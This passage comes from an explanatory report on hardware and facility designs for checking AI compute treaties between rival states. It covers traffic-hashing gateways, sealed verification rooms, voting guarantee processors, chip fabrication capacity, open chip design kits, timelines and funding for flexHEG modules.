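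The estimate for faked failures uses Meta's records from training Llama 3, which suggest one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. If each one cuts off an answer within its first 8,000 tokens, the choice of where to stop encodes about 13 bits.

The largest remaining leak, through the choice of words, reaches 40 megabits a second only in the worst case described earlier. It exists because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya argues that an auditor could reproduce the rounding exactly from a record of the chip type, the model weights, the software, the way the model was split across chips and the batch size (how many requests the chips processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. The Chinese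 company DeepSeek has also published software meant to give identical results whatever the batch size.

The gateway makes it harder to export the results of hidden computation but does not stop the computation. Some results are also small enough to export easily. A Prover could secretly test 1,000 ways of training a model and need only 10 bits to report which worked best, and the faked failures alone could carry more than 100 such answers a day. The gateway also does not limit what comes in, because user prompts are free-form text in which the Prover could hide instructions.

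Cankaya suggests an optional test that times how quickly a server returns randomly chosen pieces of data. A server takes about 100 nanoseconds to read its own memory and one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. If the Verifier fills the memory with random data and the server returns every requested piece in time, it has no room left for a hidden model. He does not know of any demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

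The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway. Computers can signal through radio waves, sound, heat or the power supply, and the Prover owns the site. Cankaya thinks radio jamming, shielded enclosures and power-line filters could realistically hold such leaks below kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send, but 11 megabytes of text would take only a day. Suitable power filters exist for secure government rooms, but workers mostly assemble and test them by hand, in numbers far too small for AI data centres.

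In an earlier post, Cankaya promised a design that needs only "trust in physics and basic cryptography". But the design also needs guards, cameras and inspectors at the building for as long as the agreement lasts. States have more experience with guarding and inspecting buildings than with dissecting chips, but the design then relies partly on trust in people instead of chips.

### Judging the records without a shared computer

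The gateway only records traffic, so someone still has to check the records against the rules. Cankaya's overview puts this work in a sealed room, possibly as small as three server racks, inside the Prover's data centre. The room holds at least three separate groups of computers, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. The groups come from different supply chains and share as little code as possible.

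The Verifier sends the hashes it wants to check into the room over a one-way link. The Prover supplies the matching data, and each group of computers confirms that the hashes match, repeats the computation and applies the agreed rules. The room releases a verdict only if the groups agree.

Repeating the work of an AI model takes powerful chips, and neither state may be able to make ones it trusts. Cankaya proposes putting a small, trusted device in charge of an untrusted AI chip. The device gives the chip the inputs but withholds the result the Prover claimed, then compares that result with the chip's answer. A chip sabotaged to cover for the Prover would therefore lack the result it needed to fake. The trusted device only has to move and compare data, which is simple enough to verify formally.

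The sealed room must meet a stricter standard than the rest of the site because the Verifier's programmable computers handle the Prover's model there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. A Verifier's computer could also leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, since the resulting lack of a verdict would be a signal. The parties would therefore need to agree on a limit for such faults.

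Cankaya's overview leaves open some of the hardest political questions, including how to respond to a mismatch and how to send an alarm that the other side cannot block or fake. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software bug or a stray particle flipping a bit. If the Verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, false alarms will destroy the agreement, but if it excuses them all, the Prover can pass off cheating as malfunction.

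Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the room. They let the Prover show mathematically that an output came from the claimed computation without revealing the model, so no Verifier computer handles the data. In work that Cankaya cites, one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Producing 3,000 such proofs would take about 28 of these chips a day, which is affordable for random checks. But leading models are much larger, and nobody has yet efficiently reproduced the chips' exact rounding inside a proof.

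The scheme is also called the Glass Perimeter, because only glass connects the two sides' electronics. The tap in the overview hashes slices of raw traffic without knowing where a model's answer begins or ends, which keeps its logic small. The Prover supplies a list that matches slices to answers, and the computers in the sealed room check that list. Simplified descriptions that use the Glass Perimeter name instead have the Verifier's computer hash one answer at a time.

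The scheme is better suited to running a finished model for users than to training one. When the model is serving users, the sealed perimeter can enclose as few as several hundred AI chips, with only light traffic crossing it. During training, far more chips exchange data constantly, so either the perimeter has to surround the whole cluster or the taps have to sit on much faster links. Newer training methods, in which separate groups of chips exchange results only occasionally, might fit better, but this is speculative.

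### Three processors that vote

Petrie and Aarne suggest a majority vote among guarantee processors from three manufacturers. This also combines chips from makers who do not trust each other, but it puts them inside one module. Engineers use a similar technique, called lock-step, in safety equipment to protect against random faults.

If *k* of *n* processors must agree before the AI chip may run, an attacker has to control *k* of them to approve forbidden work, and *n* − *k* + 1 of them to block permitted work:

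| Agreement needed | Units needed to approve forbidden work | Units needed to block permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

With only the two rivals' processors, no approval rule satisfies both sides. If one approval is enough, the Prover's own processor can approve anything. If the module needs both, the Verifier's processor can shut down the Prover's chips. Adding a third processor solves this in theory, but its maker then has the deciding vote. The rivals again need an intermediary, this time a chip company that each trusts not to side with the other.

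Voting also covers only the processors' answers. All three processors sit close to the AI chip and may share its power supply or wiring, so a compromised one might sabotage the chip without winning a vote. Each also has access to the same sensitive data and might leak it. Optical isolators could separate the processors, as they separate the two sides' equipment at the gateway, but they would make the module larger and harder to seal.

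The parties would still need a voting circuit that they all trust, though it can be tiny. A yes-or-no decision takes three AND gates and two OR gates, which an engineer could build from separate components that anyone can cut open. Signed reports need no voting circuit, because each processor can sign with its own key and outsiders can count the signatures.

### Recording compared with enforcement

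These designs are good at recording, but the flexHEG was also meant to enforce rules. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor close to the AI chip partly so that it can monitor data moving between chips. It needs that data to identify the job, because a single chip in a large training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. If the processor sits on the only path into the AI chip, it can also work without anyone knowing or trusting the chip's internal design.

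Their other main reason is control, since a state that cheated openly could disconnect the gateway and carry on computing. The Verifier would notice at once that the hashes had stopped, but could do nothing to the chips. Cankaya accepts this because he assumes that the cheating state wants to stay hidden. Such a state is deterred when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by what it would then lose, exceeds what it would gain by cheating. It can rehearse its attack in secret on a copy of the equipment, but in the real data centre it has to evade every layer of detection each time.

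| Design | What it can record | Can it enforce rules? | What both sides still have to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single shared module | Data and instructions entering and leaving each AI chip | Yes, by stopping or disabling the chip | The module's chips, firmware, keys and enclosure |
| Secure Gateway Device | Hashes of traffic entering and leaving the site | It could cut the connection but not stop the chips | Splitters, isolators, cables and every other way out of the building |
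| Low-trust system | The same hashes, optional memory checks and verdicts on sampled work | No | The same parts, plus the sealed room |
| Three voting processors | The same as a single shared module | Yes, by majority | The voting circuit, shared wiring and enclosure |

For an agreement that only requires honest records, the gateway removes the hardest inspection task, certifying a fast digital chip for both sides. Its optical parts don't become harder to inspect when traffic grows or the rules change, whereas a shared hashing chip may need a new design and another round of dissections. The gateway does require a sealed building, so a Prover that refuses foreign sensors and guards around its data centre might prefer the shared module.

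For an agreement with an off-switch, the two states also have to agree on one physical part that decides whether the chips run. Giving each state its own copy and comparing the results wouldn't avoid this, because the chips would still have to be either on or off when the copies disagreed. The shared part could be much simpler than a flexHEG. The gateway could do the recording, while a licence checker or a voting circuit made of separate components controlled the power to the AI chips. The states would then have to inspect a few thousand gates or fewer, and the enclosure that stops the Prover from wiring around them.

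## Who could make such a module, and how soon?

Factories in the United States, China, Taiwan and Europe all make chips on older processes, so neither rival would have to buy a governance module from the other. The industry generally counts feature sizes of 28 nanometres and above as mature, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Response to USTR Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2025), and all four processes in the Bochum inspection experiment meet that definition. There is far less choice of manufacturer for the newest processes. TSMC of Taiwan took 69.9 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*.

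### Where the factories are

China makes a third of the world's mature chips, in factories built with the help of more than $150 billion in state funding, according to Legis1's summary of an August 2026 report to the US Congress. Taiwan probably still has more capacity. In 2023 the market research firm TrendForce expected Taiwan's share of mature capacity to fall from 49 to 42 per cent by 2027 and China's to rise from 29 to 33 per cent (TechPowerUp, *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023*, 2023).

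The United States has about 10 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China could be the world's top semiconductor foundry hub by 2030*. China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States together had 87 per cent of wafer capacity in September 2025, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, which leaves at most 13 per cent for Europe and everyone else. These figures cover chips of every generation, so they are only a rough guide.

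| Place | Share of capacity or output | Some makers of older chips |
|---|---|---|
| China | About a third of mature chips | SMIC, Hua Hong, Nexchip |
| Taiwan | 42 per cent of mature capacity (2023 forecast for 2027) | UMC, TSMC |
| United States | About 10 per cent of contract capacity, all processes | GlobalFoundries in New York and Vermont |
| Europe | At most 13 per cent of wafer capacity, all processes | GlobalFoundries in Dresden |

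China's share of mature chipmaking capacity is likely to grow. Chinese companies account for nearly 70 per cent of the expansion in mature capacity on 12-inch wafers, while TSMC plans to cut its own over the next one to three years, according to Evertiq's *Mature-node foundry prices set to rise as AI demand tightens capacity* (2026). Demand is strong, partly because AI servers need many simple power-management chips. Liu (2026) reports in *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028* that chip designers expect tight supply to last longer than the shortage that followed the pandemic.

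Governance modules would add almost nothing to the demand for wafers. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres and would yield roughly 6,500 working chips of 10 square millimetres each, after losses at the edge and a few defects. A stock of 100,000 hashing chips would take 16 wafers, and a chip for each of four million AI accelerators would take about 620. Large factories process tens of thousands of wafers a month.

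The harder part for such a small customer is getting a production slot and preparing the design for that factory. TrendForce estimates that restarting an existing product at a different factory takes nearly a year before mass production, according to UDN's *TrendForce：大廠減產、AI周邊IC需求遽增 晶圓代工成熟製程醞釀漲價*.

### National copies or a joint run

If the two states publish one design and each makes its own copies, the chips will not be identical. Each factory gives its customers a process design kit with its own layout rules, transistor models and usually a library of standard cells, so a layout made for SMIC will not work at GlobalFoundries, or vice versa. Engineers can produce both layouts from the same hardware code, but inspectors would have to check two layouts and dissect chips from two batches. However, a saboteur at one factory could not reach the other factory's chips.

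The states would also have to decide whose copies go in which data centres. If the Prover makes the modules for its own data centres, the Verifier depends entirely on inspection to find a planted weakness. If the Verifier makes them, the Prover can still isolate them and cap what they send out. For a module that only records, it therefore makes more sense for each state to supply the modules in the other's data centres. That arrangement would not suit a module with an off-switch, because isolation is a weak defence against a hidden trigger.

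Trade policy would hinder such an exchange. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative found China's semiconductor policies "actionable" under American trade law, after an investigation focused on older chips in defence, communications and other critical industries. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the office proposed a zero tariff until June 2027 while it sought a deal, and said that Beijing had refused consultations. A government that treats ordinary Chinese chips as a problem would probably resist putting Chinese modules beside its most valuable computers. Beijing would have similar objections to modules from the GlobalFoundries plant in New York, which the US Department of Defense has accredited as a Trusted Foundry.

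Chinese factories may also depend on foreign machines. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, reports that they can run at full capacity and make money on older processes but still lag in lithography, which prints the circuit, and in high-end measuring equipment. This would not stop China from making a module, but China might want to check the imported machines too.

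A joint production run would give both states the same chip from one set of masks. Factories usually move wafers in lots of 25, so the 16 wafers needed for 100,000 hashing chips would fit in one lot. Observers from both sides could follow that lot through manufacture, which might take two or three months. They could then destroy the masks or lock them up so that nobody could make an altered batch. But observers would not learn a doping machine's settings by watching a wafer go in, so the laboratory would still have to check the doping in a sample.

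The run would need a site that both sides accept. Taiwan has the most experience, but Beijing claims the island, so it would be an awkward choice. Singapore is more neutral, and GlobalFoundries already makes 28-nanometre chips there. But GlobalFoundries is American, and most of the contract factories in Singapore and Malaysia belong to foreign companies. The two governments might have to rent a production line, bring their own staff and keep other customers' designs out of sight.

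### Published kits and open chips

Most factories share their process design kits only under a confidentiality agreement, which can stop a customer from publishing a full layout. But Google and the American manufacturer SkyWater released an open 130-nanometre kit in 2020. GlobalFoundries later opened one for a 180-nanometre process, and the German research institute IHP opened one at 130 nanometres. With kits like these, rival states could publish everything from the hardware code to the shapes on the masks.

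Those processes are good enough for the simplest modules. With the round values used for imaging, a licence checker with 40,000 transistors would cover about 0.07 square millimetres at 130 nanometres. The hashing chip would cover about 17 square millimetres, which is inconveniently large but possible to make. Its fast connections would be the bigger obstacle, since they usually need specialised analogue circuits that a kit does not include.

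The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang does not think the open kits are ready for commercial products. In bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*, he estimates that open chipmaking could need more than a decade to produce economically competitive chips like his, which combine a processor, memory and other functions. A treaty module doesn't have to compete on price, so the open kits could become useful for making one much sooner.

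OpenTitan, the published security-chip design, is the furthest along. By February 2025 its developers had samples of production silicon and expected it in Chromebooks that year, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). The first Chromebooks shipped a little late, with a chip made by Taiwan's Nuvoton. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced them in March 2026 and said Google expected to start using the chip in its data centres later that year.

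The project had then been running for about seven years, with more than 275 contributors and over 40,000 tests a night. Rival states could avoid much of that work by starting from the same code, which they are free to use to manufacture their own chips. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested the chip's resistance to physical attack, working with the design teams at Google, Nuvoton and lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains the project. The tests led to several improvements, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. The design is a better starting point than most, but all the organisations involved come from countries on good terms with Washington.

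OpenTitan would also need changes. Google promotes a feature called ownership transfer, which lets a new owner take full control of the chip's updates. That suits a company buying servers, but in a governance module it would let the Prover replace the agreed rules. The parties would have to split that authority between them or remove the feature.

Huang's Baochip-1x is a 22-nanometre microcontroller, made by TSMC, for people who want to inspect their chips. It includes cryptographic circuits and tamper sensors. According to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, its package lets the owner shine infrared light through the silicon and check the rough layout of the circuits without destroying the chip. This could reveal a swapped die in any installed module, but not a change to a single cell.

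The chip is only partly open. Huang has published the logic that processes data, but the internal bus, USB connection, voltage regulators and pin drivers remain closed. He argues that the closed parts behave like wires, since what goes in should come out unchanged, but he concedes that this cannot rule out a back door. To save money, he put his processor in the spare space on a chip that the company CrossBar was already making, so every Baochip also contains a proprietary Arm processor that is switched off. A rival state's inspectors could also reasonably reject a device that is meant to do only one job but contains a complete spare computer.

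Huang also explains why companies rarely build such chips. Security certification awards points for anything that makes an attack harder, including secrecy, so a published design can score lower than a closed one. Banks and governments buy certified chips, so manufacturers have little reason to publish their designs and lose points. Rival states could write their own standard for a treaty module, but they would lose the benefit of existing certificates.

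### Lead times and costs

Petrie and Aarne aim to have a module ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. A module designed into new AI chips would miss the 2027 target by years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs. New chips then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started in late 2026, the new chips would do so between mid-2030 and late 2034.

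Adding a separate module to existing chips would be faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that one version of the flexHEG could probably be designed and tested in under two years. Two years later, there is still no public record of a complete module that has passed independent tests. The estimate was for how long the work would take once funded, so the delay does not show that it was wrong.

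| Route | Published estimate | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap built from FPGA cards on sale today | A small demonstration "quickly", with no figure | Tests against a capable attacker |
| FlexHEG added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, plus installation | A finished module and enclosure |
| FlexHEG built into new AI chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips | Cooperation from the AI chipmakers |
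| Operation counters built into AI chips | 5.5 to 8 years to spread widely | A working prototype |

The first row comes from Cankaya and colleagues, who think one server or rack on each side would be enough for a realistic demonstration. The last row combines two figures that Ansari quotes, 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread.

Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a retrofitted module in an unused drive slot in the server, or on the plug-in management card that some servers have instead of a chip soldered to the main board. The owner can replace that card without replacing the board, and it already receives power readings. But the card is away from the main data path, so an attacker could falsify the data it receives more easily than on a network card. Retrofitting is particularly important for China, because US export rules prevent it from buying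 Nvidia's newest chips, and a feature built into those chips would not cover the ones it already has.

The casing may take longer to develop than the processor, because it has to let the AI chip's heat out without letting a probe in. Petrie and Aarne describe porous metal foam for air cooling, and a closed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop at the casing wall. They expect a casing around a whole tray or rack to be quicker to develop than one around each chip, because it does not have to fit a particular chip so closely. But one breach would then expose many chips, and technicians could not open the casing to replace a failed chip. Seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring should be fairly simple to adapt if the agreement needs only evidence of tampering.

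Manufacturing the chips themselves would be cheap. From 2021 the company Efabless sold space on shared 130-nanometre production runs, where several customers split the cost of the masks. A slot cost $9,750 and came with about 100 packaged chips, which would have been plenty for a prototype licence checker. Efabless closed in 2025. A private set of masks typically costs several hundred thousand dollars on an older process and more than a million at 28 nanometres. A million dollars spread over 100,000 modules is $10 per module.

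Most of the money would go on engineering, security testing and enclosures, for which there are no good public figures. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI companies would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in normal circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation and 20 per cent if leaders strongly supported the scheme. For a $30,000 chip, those increases would be $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. A licence checker could easily fit the lowest budget, but a flexHEG with a fast processor and a casing that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it might not.

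### Prototypes and funding

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the power-measuring flexHEG prototype. It works from outside the AI chip, so it cannot stop the chip's work. Enclosures are also at an early stage. Petrie and Aarne describe a prototype that detects intruders by changes in how radio waves reflect inside the casing, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes, and an attacker would try other materials. Baker and colleagues list network taps, power sensors, tamper-proof casings and small trusted clusters among the technologies that still need to be developed, then tested in pilot projects and by deliberate attempts to break them.

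Philanthropists have paid for most of the publicly known development. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, $2.7 million of it from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The largest sums went to the company Earendil ($1.34 million for two projects) and to Amodo Design ($1.23 million), which is also studying optical splitters. TamperSec, which works on tamper protection, was to receive $461,000, and most of the rest was for American universities. Tallinn separately gave Saturn Data $500,000 to work on prototypes, as recorded in Longterm Wiki's *To support work on prototyping flexible hardware-enabled [chip] governors, or “FlexHEGs*. These grants total about $4.6 million, roughly the price of 150 H100 chips.

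More money has followed from Longview Philanthropy, whose *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, enclosures and teams to attack them. Its stated purposes include both verifying international agreements and enforcing export controls. That could make the results harder to share, because Beijing is unlikely to welcome a device from a programme that also aims to keep chips out of China.

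The British government's research funder ARIA commissioned the flexHEG reports, but there is no public sign that Washington or Beijing has built or tested a module for use with the other. None of the recipients named in the 2024 funding round is Chinese. The closest precedent is the AVNG, a Russian-built plutonium detector that had official backing from the American and Russian governments for years. A small joint test of a network tap would need far less government support, since each side could bring its own rack of computers and commercial FPGA cards.
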